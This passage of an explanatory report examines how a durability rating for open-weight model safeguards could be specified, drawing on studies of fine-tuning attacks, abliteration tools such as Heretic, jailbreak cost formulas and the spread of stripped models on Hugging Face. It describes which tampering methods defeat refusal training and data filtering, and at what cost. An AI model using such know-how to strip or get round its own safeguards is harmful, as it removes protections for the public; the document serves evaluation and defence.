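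Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models each, and no defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tried a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After they tuned the settings of Booster, one of the look-ahead defences, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07 under this attack, but it was still at least 0.82 under the full attack. Booster may therefore be useful against careless users or a small amount of harmful data, much as a residential container may keep out someone with hand tools but not someone with a power saw.

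All of these tests concentrate on fine-tuning, but some studies from 2026 defeated defences without any.

### Why the results don't add up to a scale

The main tests differ both in the size of the attack and in what counts as failure:

| Study | Safeguard | Largest attack | When the safeguard has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zloczower and colleagues | Refusal | 3,375 steps on 9,000 examples | No fixed threshold |
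| Hossain and colleagues | Refusal | Best of 40 attempts for each of nine attacks | No fixed threshold for harmfulness, but capability may fall by at most 10% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered biology texts | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | The model matches an unfiltered one on biology questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtered viral proteins | 5,000 steps, 1.3 billion tokens | The model matches an unfiltered one of the same size on the task |

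The table's step counts for filtering (10,000) and refusal (3,375) are not directly comparable, so their ratio doesn't measure relative durability. To undo refusal, an attacker only has to change how the model responds, but undoing filtering requires teaching it facts. The models also differ in size and purpose.

Even scores from the same measure can differ between studies. Zloczower and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues both measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT. In the first study, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B ended at 0.528 at the highest learning rate. In the second, Llama-3-8B reached 0.88 in its worst case. The two models are very similar, so the difference probably comes from the attacks and the test questions. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that a safeguard failed almost completely in one study, while the same score in the other could mean that a safeguard partly held.

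Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the researchers attack the defended and undefended models in the same way. On these comparisons, the two groups largely agree. Both tested Booster and SDD, and both found cases in which the defended model ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one.

### Few developers report such tests

Most of this evidence comes from outside researchers, who tested models they could afford to attack, usually those with eight billion parameters or fewer. Developers could add results for their own models before release, but they rarely do. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded text model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported any tampering tests. None of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, though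 six mentioned selecting training data for safety. The reports for six image and video generators didn't mention tampering tests either, even though people commonly use these models to make deepfakes.

Developers may run tests without publishing them, and Casper and colleagues warn against reading their survey as a scorecard. Practice may have improved since October 2025, but the review by Paskov and colleagues, which covers releases up to April 2026, doesn't suggest a big change. Casper and colleagues think that private companies currently have little incentive to work on durable safeguards. Companies probably have little incentive to publish tests either, since a developer who reports that its safeguards failed after 300 steps looks worse than a competitor who reports nothing.

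## What would a durability rating for a model have to specify?

A durability rating for an AI model would have to specify at least seven things. Each has a precedent in product certification or AI research, but nobody has combined them for models yet, so the combination is a proposal.

| Item | What the issuer states | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact weights and the claim about their safeguards | Common Criteria's target of evaluation and security target |
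| Attacker | Skills, knowledge, team, money and time | Common Criteria's attack potential |
| Means | The kinds of tampering the testers tried | UL's lists of tools |
| Clock | The effort each attack took | UL's net working time |
| Failure | The result that counts as a successful attack | UL's six-square-inch hole |
| Aggregation | How several attacks produce one grade | The lowest-scoring attack under EN 1143-1 and Common Criteria |
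| Reporting | Results throughout the attack, repeat runs, and the budget at which the testers stopped | Cost curves in research on fine-tuning attacks |

### The model and the claim

A rating applies to one exact set of weights, which the issuer can identify by hash. A version compressed to run on a laptop has a different hash and may respond differently to an attack, so it needs its own test or at least a good reason to expect the same result.

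A durability rating should apply to a specific model rather than to a defence method in general. Zloczower and colleagues built the defended models in their study themselves, and they stress that their comparison concerns those particular versions. VAA did far better on Zephyr than on Qwen3, so "protected with VAA" on a download page would mean very little.

The claim has to be specific enough for somebody to refute. "The model is safe" is too vague, but "the model declines to help with cyberattacks" can be tested, and so can "the model contains no more knowledge about enhancing viruses than one trained without the relevant papers". The issuer also has to name the fields the claim covers, because protection can vary a lot between them. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker would spend about $102 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in chemistry, but they found no such jailbreak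 in biology.

A durability rating should also specify which tools and documents the testers gave the model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model whenever they change its training, architecture or use of tools. Most of these changes produce new weights and therefore a new target. Adding a search tool leaves the weights unchanged, but it may let the model find information that its developer filtered out of the training data.

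### The attacker

Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of attacker. Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers use public fine-tuning and model-editing software on a single server. Professional teams can fine-tune every weight and build software around the model. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model.

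These types suit open-weight models well, but they have no figures attached, so two laboratories might easily disagree about what a professional team can afford. RAND (2024) has a more precise scheme of five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, each able to do everything the one below it can. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives an OC1 attacker limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition of OC2 as roughly one person with broad skills in information security, several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 corresponds to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 covers the standard operations of the world's most capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies, and OC5 covers their top-priority operations.

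However, RAND wrote these classes for attackers who steal secret weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them for the theft of research ideas. Parts of the definitions don't fit tampering. For instance, an OC2 attacker starts without access to the organisation, but nobody needs that access to tamper with a published model. Tampering also takes different skills. Someone who can break into a company's network may never have fine-tuned a model, and a good machine-learning engineer may not recognise a wrong answer about viruses.

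The budgets are still useful for comparison. Undoing the data filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models costs less than $200 in computing, so even an OC1 attacker could afford to try it five times. But if good attack data costs tens of thousands of dollars, as they suggest it could, the attack is too expensive for both OC1 and OC2 attackers. A rating based only on computing costs would then put the attack two classes too low.

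*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing attackers by six attributes instead of a single class: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes distinguish an engineer's skills from a biologist's. A rating could specify one person who has fine-tuned language models but has no training in biology, and who has a server with eight graphics processors, four weeks, $10,000 and only public data.

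Zhang wants evaluators to settle this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. That seems especially important for a rating, because a developer whose model failed after two weeks of attacks could otherwise describe the attacker as having only one week.

The size of the model also affects which attackers matter. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But any of these actors can publish a copy with the safeguards removed for everyone else to use, so a rating that considered only ordinary users' attacks would offer little reassurance.

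### The permitted means

UL publishes which tools its testers may use for each class of safe. For models, Tse and colleagues list eight kinds of intervention that a worst-case analysis should cover:

- fine-tuning
- steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations while it runs
- editing particular weights to change a fact or habit
- pruning, or deleting weights that seem unimportant
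- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory
- distillation, in which a second model learns from the first one's answers
- merging the weights with those of another model
- inserting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves

Honest users do several of these things every day. The list should also include fine-tuning on harmless data, since Tse and colleagues cite unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Testers should also try ordinary prompts before any tampering. If a published jailbreak already works, it doesn't matter how long fine-tuning would take.

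Developers will prepare for a fixed list of attacks, so the rating must also require testers to try attacks designed for the particular defence. For example, CTRAP trains a model to answer ordinary conversation with an error message after harmful fine-tuning, so the natural attack is to mix ordinary conversations into the harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues did not try this. They gave every defence the same attack, using only harmful data, so that nobody could attribute the results to a stronger or more specialised attacker. That was sensible for their question, but a model that survived has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how its defence works.

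Timm and colleagues also leave out adapted attacks, since they exclude methods that repeatedly change a prompt based on the model's responses. They plan to consider those methods in later versions of their standard.

It is difficult to check whether testers have tried hard enough to adapt their attacks to the defence. An issuer could at least give them the defence's training code and a full description of how it works, reserve part of the budget for adapted attacks, and publish what the testers tried. UL's testers similarly study the manufacturer's drawings before they choose where to drill.

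### The clock

Researchers can measure the same attack in many units. The table does so for one of the fine-tuning runs by Zloczower and colleagues.

| Unit | One run | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3,375 | How much text each step covers |
| Examples | 27,000 shown, 9,000 of them different | How long, good or hard to find they are |
| Tokens | At most 13.8 million | The size of the model |
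| GPU-hours | Not published | The type of processor |
| Dollars | Perhaps $2 to $8 for computing | Labour and data, unless the issuer adds them |
| Expert hours | Not published | Computing, and how good the expert is |

The token figure is a ceiling, because no example had more than 512 tokens. The dollar figure is a rough estimate, scaled down from attacks by O'Brien and colleagues on models of about the same size. Those attacks used 305 million tokens and cost around $50 or $170 per run, and this run used at most 1/22 as many tokens. The estimate is still useful, because an attack of 3,375 steps sounds like a serious test until readers learn that it probably cost less than $10.

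Zloczower and colleagues count only the tokens in the answers, and they warn that the count depends on how each model splits up text. They give no GPU-hours because their records leave out much of the work of generating and judging answers. They evaluated 2,016 saved models on 1,000 harmful requests each, which produced more than two million answers. An attacker could check a stripped model with a few dozen questions, so a rating should count the resources an attacker would need and leave out those used to measure the attack. UL likewise stops the clock when its testers step back to look at the safe.

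Training examples matter most when they are scarce. They usually aren't scarce for an attacker who wants to remove refusals, because the attacker can prompt the model to write the harmful examples, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite. For an attacker who wants to restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data, finding the data may be the hardest part.

No single unit covers computing, expertise and data, so the most useful label would probably give the computing in both dollars and GPU-hours, the expert's time in hours, and a description of the data. Readers could use the GPU-hours to recalculate the price when processors get cheaper. Common Criteria would add all of this up into points, but that requires knowing how much extra computing can replace an hour of expertise, and nobody has measured this for tampering.

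The issuer also has to say whether the figures include developing the attack. RAND warns that capable states build tools once and reuse them, so each later attack costs them much less than the first. The smartcard method deals with this by scoring identification and exploitation separately, and a model's label could do the same.

### Hours and dollars for hosted models

Two organisations have measured how much effort it takes to get past safeguards on hosted models. Both used prompts rather than tampering, but their methods would mostly work for open weights too.

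UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked across a range of requests for help with biological misuse. Attacking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, but the second took roughly 40 times as long.

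Hours of expert work are easy to understand, and they capture the skill and ingenuity that a count of training steps omits. But they depend on who attacks the model and what has already been published. Another expert might have needed two hours or twenty, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The first model took ten minutes to break mostly because somebody had already published the weakness. If the new jailbreak became public and the company did nothing, the second model might also take only ten minutes. UK AISI reports that open-weight models can be broken very quickly compared with well-defended hosted models.

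Timm and colleagues measure cost in dollars. They imagine an attacker who tests candidate jailbreaks in random order. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight harmful requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. Survivors get a total of 103 attempts, and the attacker stops at the first one that succeeds on at least 75%. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × N/W × r.

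Here c is the average cost of an attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the first stage, N is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both stages, and r is a correction for near-duplicates, because ten variations on one trick reveal less weakness than ten different tricks.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first stage, and 20 out of 1,000 pass both. The attacker then needs 50 candidates, at an average of 17.5 attempts each, which costs $87.50. If many of the successes resemble each other and r is 1.5, the cost rises to about $131.

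When no candidate works, W is zero and the formula fails. Timm and colleagues then use 3 in place of W, because if more than three in 1,000 candidates worked, a test of 1,000 would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The result is a lower bound, which they write as ">$14.2k".

This is a good way to report a test that found nothing, but the bound is the same in all twelve combinations of model and field where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. The bound also applies to the average cost of a random search. Even if that average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for under $1,500. The attacker also has the researchers' own toolkit, so the figures are meant for comparing models, not for estimating what a real criminal would pay.

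A safeguard's grade depends on the assumed attacker. Timm and colleagues call safeguards weak if the attack costs under $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. For cyberattacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards are moderate, at $581. If the attacker skips the first stage and gives every candidate the full test, the cost rises to $6,200 and the same safeguards are strong. The order of the models stays the same, but a buyer who saw only the word "strong" would not know that the grade depended on the attacker skipping the first stage.

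For tampering, the candidates would be fine-tuning recipes instead of prompts. If one recipe in 40 works and each costs $8 to try, the expected cost is $320, or less for an attacker who learns from the failures.

### When has the safeguard failed?

The rating has to define failure in terms of both harmfulness and capability. One possible rule is that the safeguard has failed if

H ≥ 0.8 × H_ref and C ≥ 0.9 × C_ref.

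H and C are the harmfulness and general capability of the attacked model. H_ref is the harmfulness the undefended reference model reaches under the same attack, and C_ref is the reference model's capability before the attack. The fractions are examples, but an issuer would have to set the actual values in advance.

All six defended versions of Llama-3.1 easily met the first condition at the highest learning rate. CTRAP on Zephyr is harder to judge, because the attacked model was very harmful but had only 75% of the undefended model's capability. The safeguard held under this rule, but it might well have failed with a capability threshold of 70%. A reviewer who worries about mass-produced hate speech, which doesn't require a very capable model, would presumably want the lower threshold.

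Using the undefended model's capability as the baseline stops a developer from hiding the damage done by the defence, something the 10% limit used by Hossain and colleagues allows. But it also means that a badly damaged model can never fail, because it is never useful enough to reach the threshold. An issuer should therefore print the model's capability at release on the label and refuse to grade any model that starts below the threshold.

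The reference model may be hard to get. Zloczower and colleagues use the original chat model, which has ordinary safety training but none of the added defences. When the safeguard is data filtering, the reference is a second model trained on the unfiltered data, and few companies will want to train a large model twice just for a rating. UK AISI's cheaper solution is to count an attack as successful if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. How well this works depends on how closely the two models match.

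Whoever judges the answers also makes mistakes. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and compared the labels with an automatic judge's. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that the judge had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the other answers as successes. Such a judge would make a model look more resistant than it is. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, and a confident but wrong recipe may be of little use.

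### The cheapest attack sets the grade

Common Criteria evaluators and European safe testers both grade a product by the successful attack that scores lowest. For a model, the grade would be

G = min cost(a), taking the minimum over all attacks a in the tested set A.

It makes sense to base the grade on the successful attack that takes the least effort, because attackers can choose their method. However, trying more attacks can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. A careless laboratory that tries two attacks will therefore tend to award better grades than a careful one that tries twenty, which gives developers a reason to choose the careless one. Grades are comparable only if all laboratories try at least the same required set of attacks. The effort counted for each attack should also include the failed attempts an attacker would expect to make, since otherwise a single lucky run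 could determine the grade.

The issuer should report a grade for each field as well as the overall grade, which is the lowest of them. Buyers of FIPS 140 devices similarly need the physical security level as well as the overall level. Someone who downloads a model for a chemistry classroom learns little from an overall grade that reflects weak safeguards in cybersecurity.

Averages avoid some of these difficulties but create worse ones. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), by a French working group on AI security, scores how easy an attack is. It uses nearly the same factors as Common Criteria:

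ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5.

Each factor scores from one to three points, with three for the easiest attacks. An attack that takes up to a day scores three for time, while one that takes weeks or months scores one. The final score is the average, rounded to a whole number. In the working group's example, corrupting a public chatbot that learns from its users scores three on every factor because anybody could do it.

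Applied to open weights, the scale has an odd consequence. Access always scores three, because the public can download the model. Knowledge scores at least two, since an attacker needs to know at most the technical details of the model, which are public too. Suppose an attack takes months, the resources of a state and very advanced skills, so that the other three factors score one each. The average is

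(1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 1.6,

which rounds up to two. The scale could therefore never classify an attack on an open-weight model as difficult, however good the safeguards were. Leaving out access would fix this, as the average would fall to 1.25.

That would be a fair adaptation, because Campus Cyber and Hub France IA tell readers to adjust the scale to their own situation. They call the assessment purely subjective and the time factor particularly fragile, since an attack that took a day three years ago may be quicker now. The scale works reasonably well for helping organisations compare threats, as they intended, but its three levels are too coarse for a rating. A run that takes an hour and one that takes a day would score the same, even though the second might cost twenty times as much.

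### Reporting a test that found no break

A single grade doesn't show how the attack developed. A curve that plots harmfulness and capability against the attacker's effort lets readers see whether harmfulness was still rising when the testers stopped, and apply their own definition of failure. The plot should also include the undefended model's curve, as in the study by Zloczower and colleagues. Testers should add some separate short runs to represent attackers with small budgets.

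They also need to repeat each attack with different random seeds. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p and that n independent runs all fail. The highest value of p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed runs | Success rate that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

One failed run is therefore almost no evidence of what will happen to an attacker who tries again. Ten runs give much better evidence, but an attack that works one time in four would still be cheap if each attempt costs a few dollars. Repeating everything 59 times would be expensive for a large model, but testers could save money by measuring most of the repeats only at the end.

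If no attack succeeds, the label should read "no break found within this budget", followed by the budget. No test can support the much stronger claim "unbreakable". Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The "strong" band that Timm and colleagues use covers both a jailbreak that costs $6,200 and a search that found none. A rating should separate these cases, because in the first an attacker knows that a way in exists.

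### A sample label

VAA on Zephyr, the one clear exception among the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested, is a natural candidate for a good grade. With the published figures, its label would look like this:

| Item | VAA on Zephyr-7B-β |
|---|---|
| Target | A version the researchers built and did not release, so there is no public file to compare with a hash |
| Claim | Refuses harmful requests from a general collection |
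| Attacker | Not specified; closest to a skilled developer with public tools |
| Means | LoRA fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, at three learning rates; no attack adapted to VAA |
| Clock | 3,375 steps per run, or 9,000 examples shown three times; no GPU-hours, dollars or expert hours |
| Failure | No fixed threshold |
| Harmfulness | Never above 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Capability | 0.425 at release and 0.378 after the attack at the highest learning rate; 0.664 for the undefended model at release |
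| Aggregation | Worst result from three runs of one kind of attack |
| Repeats | One seed |
| Result | No break found within 3,375 steps |

The result in the last line is much less impressive when read with the rest of the label. The defended model starts far below the capability threshold suggested above, so an issuer would refuse to grade it. The scores also understate the real loss, because guessing alone earns about a quarter of the points on most of the questions. If testers instead allowed the model to lose 10% of its own starting score, the limit would be 0.383, and the model would narrowly miss it after the strongest attack.

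The damage may explain part of the low harmfulness, because the judge scores useful answers higher and a weak model may comply without being much help.

A model can also average 0.069 and still fail seriously. It would get that score if it answered 69 of the 1,000 requests perfectly and refused the rest, and those 69 might all concern the same subject. The researchers collected one answer per request, always taking the most likely next word, but an attacker can ask repeatedly and keep the best answer.

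The label also doesn't show how the model would respond to attacks the testers didn't try, such as abliteration, training on other data, training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, or a fourth pass through the same 9,000 examples. Because the testers ran only one seed at each learning rate, the test doesn't rule out that the same recipe usually works.

A reader could conclude that one fine-tuning recipe, tried once at each of three learning rates, did not make an already weakened model much more harmful. An attacker with $1,000 could try more than a hundred other recipes at perhaps $8 a run.

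## What is a rating worth when one successful attack can be copied?

An attacker who tries a hundred attacks on an open-weight model needs only one to work, and can then upload the model without its safeguards for others to use. That makes a durability rating less reassuring than a burglary rating. Burglars have to open each safe separately, so a safe that takes an hour to open delays every burglar by an hour. The minutes on the label also matter because guards may arrive before the safe is open. Nobody watches an attack on a downloaded file, and any number of people can attack their own copies at once.

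### How far does a stripped copy spread?

If breaking into one safe costs c, breaking into N of them costs about N × c. For a model, the total is

F + N × d,

where F is the cost of removing the safeguard once and d is the cost of downloading the result, which is close to zero. The average cost per user is F/N + d, so it falls as more people download the copy.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. If somebody spent $1 million stripping the safeguards from a model and the copy got that many downloads, the cost would be about $65 per download. A typical copy probably gets fewer. The tenth most popular model had over 2.5 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least a seventh of the total. One person may also download a file several times.

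Copies of new models with their safeguards removed can appear within hours. Journalists used Heretic, a public program that automates abliteration, to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and that people had made more than 3,500 models with the program and downloaded them 13 million times. These are his own figures. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

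Removing the safeguards from larger models takes slightly longer. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism writes that people have stripped large open-weight systems within days of release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that stripped versions of nine of the ten models it studied were already public. Its author then published five stripped versions of the tenth.

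Usually one person strips the safeguards from a model and others spread it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions, many of which run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, but only 24% of them also repackaged models. Others made about 1,800 repackaged versions of one producer's 192 originals. The counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its precision.

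Nearly all this evidence concerns models that had lost their refusals. Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data takes suitable data as well as a tool like Heretic. Models with that knowledge restored may therefore appear more slowly, but they are just as easy to share once somebody has made them.

### Nobody responds to the attack

An attack on a downloaded model sets off no alarm, so nobody will come to stop it, however long it takes. A bank that finds drill marks on its safe can move the contents before the burglar returns, but a model's developer never sees the failed attempts. Tse and colleagues add that developers can't monitor how people use the released weights or trace misuse to its source.

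Attackers can also save time by working in parallel. If 40 fine-tuning recipes take an hour each, trying them all takes 40 hours on one rented processor, or one hour on 40 processors for about the same price. UL's two testers couldn't speed up their attack this way by adding 38 people, because there isn't room for that many at the door. Elapsed hours are therefore a poor measure of a model's resistance to automated attacks, and processor-hours or dollars are better.

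Different people can also attack the same model independently. If each of K attackers has a chance q of removing the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^K.

If q is 1% and 100 attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If all 1,055 producers that 10a Labs counted tried, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A laboratory could therefore correctly report that a typical attacker has a 99% chance of failing, yet a copy of the model without its safeguards might still be online within a week.

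The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. In early 2026, a single program, Heretic, produced 54% of new stripped models. If a safeguard defeats Heretic, hundreds of its users will fail together, at least until somebody improves the program. The real chance of a break is then lower than the formula suggests and depends mostly on the few people who can invent a new attack.

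### What the smartcard table would say

The EU's scoring table for smartcards gives separate points for working out an attack and for repeating it, so it can show how much copying matters. The calculation below is only an illustration, because no certification body applies the table to AI models. It assumes that attackers need only public information about the model. The last column applies to people who download a copy with the safeguards already removed.

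| Factor | Ordinary attack | Most demanding attack | Using the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day: 1 | Over four months: 6 | Under an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Experts in several fields: 7 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | One download: 0 | One download: 0 | One download: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Several kinds of bespoke: 7 | None or standard: 0 to 2 |
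| Total | 4 | 20 | 0 to 2 |

The ordinary attack scores at most 6 points, and a smartcard needs 16 for the lowest rating. The most demanding attack scores 20 to 22, which earns a Basic or Enhanced-Basic rating. A smartcard that was equally hard to attack the first time could earn a High rating if each repeat took an expert several weeks with bespoke equipment. Exploitation would then add 6 + 4 + 6 = 16 points, for a total of 36.

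Even 20 points may be too high a score for the model. Attackers can rent processors, and if evaluators therefore treated them as standard equipment, the most demanding attack would score only 14 to 16. Evaluators also have to extrapolate from measurements to justify the score for "over four months", and nobody has a rule for extrapolating how long a model's safeguards last.

An attack could score higher in several ways. ENISA says an attack that uses bespoke equipment should count as at least Moderate, apparently even if its total is lower. Running the stripped copy of a very large model might also require a server costing more than €200,000, which would raise the equipment score from 2 to 6. The most demanding attack would then total 26 points, or Moderate, unless users could rent the server.

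An attack would gain another nine points, reaching 29 to 31, if it required secret information about the defence that only a few people at the company had. A score of 31 is High. But attackers already have all the weights, and if they found a way around the defence without the secret, that attack would score lower and determine the grade. Evaluators could also rate the attack "not practical", and therefore High, but nobody has shown that a model's safeguards would last the three to five years that ENISA suggests as a general limit.

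Under the scheme's rules, a stolen master key leaves no points for exploitation. Applying the same rule to stripped models would reduce the totals to 4 and 20. A stripped model is arguably worse than a stolen master key, because the thief still has to do something with the key, such as forging a card, while the model is ready to use.

### The first break may still be hard

Copying a successful attack takes almost no effort, but somebody has to carry out the first one. Most people who publish models stripped of their safeguards are probably not specialists. Of the producers 10a Labs counted, 61% had published just one. Before Heretic came out in late 2025, they needed some understanding of a model's internal workings. Heretic reduced the job to a single command, and the number of new stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Other things also changed during that time, including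 which models were available to strip. But if easier removal accounts for some of the rise, safeguards that are harder to remove should keep some people from producing stripped models.

A harder safeguard may also make a successful attacker less likely to share the result. Hobbyists give their work away, but a criminal group or intelligence service that spent $1 million on an attack might prefer to keep the result to itself, as rival criminals may do with a smartcard attack. The example of $65 per download therefore depends on somebody being willing to spend $1 million and then publish the model.

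Companies might do it for profit, though they could sell access without publishing anything. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a startup that launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3 the month after Z.ai released the original. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models, according to 10a Labs.

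Such services also weaken the protection that comes from a model's size. Few people could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home, but a customer of a hosted service needs only an ordinary computer. The Combating Terrorism Center's article calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". A hosted service does, however, have an operator who can respond to misuse. Abliteration told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so it evidently can restrict them. A provider could also check its customers and ban some, if it wanted to or the law required it.

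### What defenders can do with a delay

A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it lasts long enough for people to fix the weaknesses that the model would help attackers exploit.

Cybersecurity offers the best example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and initially gave it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before the arrival of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable abilities. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its release as a success, and vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found. But a head start of several months is clearly worth something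 when defenders use it.

That head start came from withholding the weights, and a durable safeguard wouldn't automatically produce the same result. A safeguard that keeps criminals from searching for vulnerabilities also hinders defenders who download the same file, so the developer would have to give defenders a less restricted version. Developers can also create a delay by waiting to release the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A durable safeguard has the advantage of letting everyone else use the rest of the model during the delay.

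The delay also ends when another open model offers the same abilities with weaker protection. Suppose a developer released an open model as capable as the best closed ones, with a safeguard that lasted a year. Given the four-to-seven-month gap AISI measured on cyber tasks, a less careful company might release an equally capable open model after only about half a year. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, so less careful releases are a realistic possibility.

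A six-month delay helps most when defenders can use it to fix vulnerabilities. A company that installs a security update during that time no longer has that vulnerability when the model stripped of its safeguards becomes available. No similar update protects against instructions for making explosives, so a delay would still postpone the harm, but defenders could do less with the time.

### Takedowns and inconvenience

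Hosts can remove stripped models, but they do so inconsistently. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A month later it was still hosting another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same account. The site's policy prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, but a model stripped of its refusals wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models in its sample.

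Users can also move the files to another host. When the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Weidmann is preparing to keep Heretic available if hosts remove abliterated models.

Removing the accounts that repackage models might achieve more than pursuing the people who strip out the safeguards. 10a Labs found that three accounts produced 52% of all compressed versions. One of these accounts, which produced 936 versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere. Other people could also take over the repackaging, which requires no skill in removing safeguards.

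Inconvenience probably stops some casual misusers. The number of new applications built on stripped models began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before Heretic increased the supply. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. If so, many developers use whatever is easiest to install and don't search for the most capable stripped model. Even so, 10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious.

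It is less clear how much harm stripped models have caused. Michigan Public describes the evidence as anecdotal and mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That counts somewhat against the most alarming predictions, but investigations take time, and a model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no records with a provider.

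### Which uses of a rating survive copying?

For a reviewer deciding whether to release a model, a bad rating is more informative than a good one. If a laboratory removes the safeguard for $200 with public tools, the reviewer should assume that a stripped copy will soon be available to everyone, including people who couldn't have made it. A good rating shows only that the attackers in the test failed. It can still support a release if the safeguard only has to last a limited time, for instance because defenders expect to finish an important security update within three months. The reviewer would then want to know how soon anyone is likely to publish a stripped copy, which depends on both how many people will try and how much effort each of them needs.

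A rating could also help organisations that want to keep the safeguards. A school that fine-tunes a model on its own lesson plans may weaken the refusals by accident. With a rating for resistance to harmless fine-tuning, the school would know how much training it could do before it had to test the model again. The rating would be useful even if someone had published a copy without safeguards, because each school fine-tunes its own model and has no reason to look for that copy. Researchers who compare defences can also ignore copying, since they want to know which safeguard takes more effort to remove.

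Ratings would work best for models that aren't fully open. If a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, it can inspect the results, close an account and delete the modified version. Suppose it checks every customer's model once a day. A safeguard that takes three days of fine-tuning to remove would give the company time to stop the attack, provided that its checks detect it and the customer can't speed it up by renting more processors.

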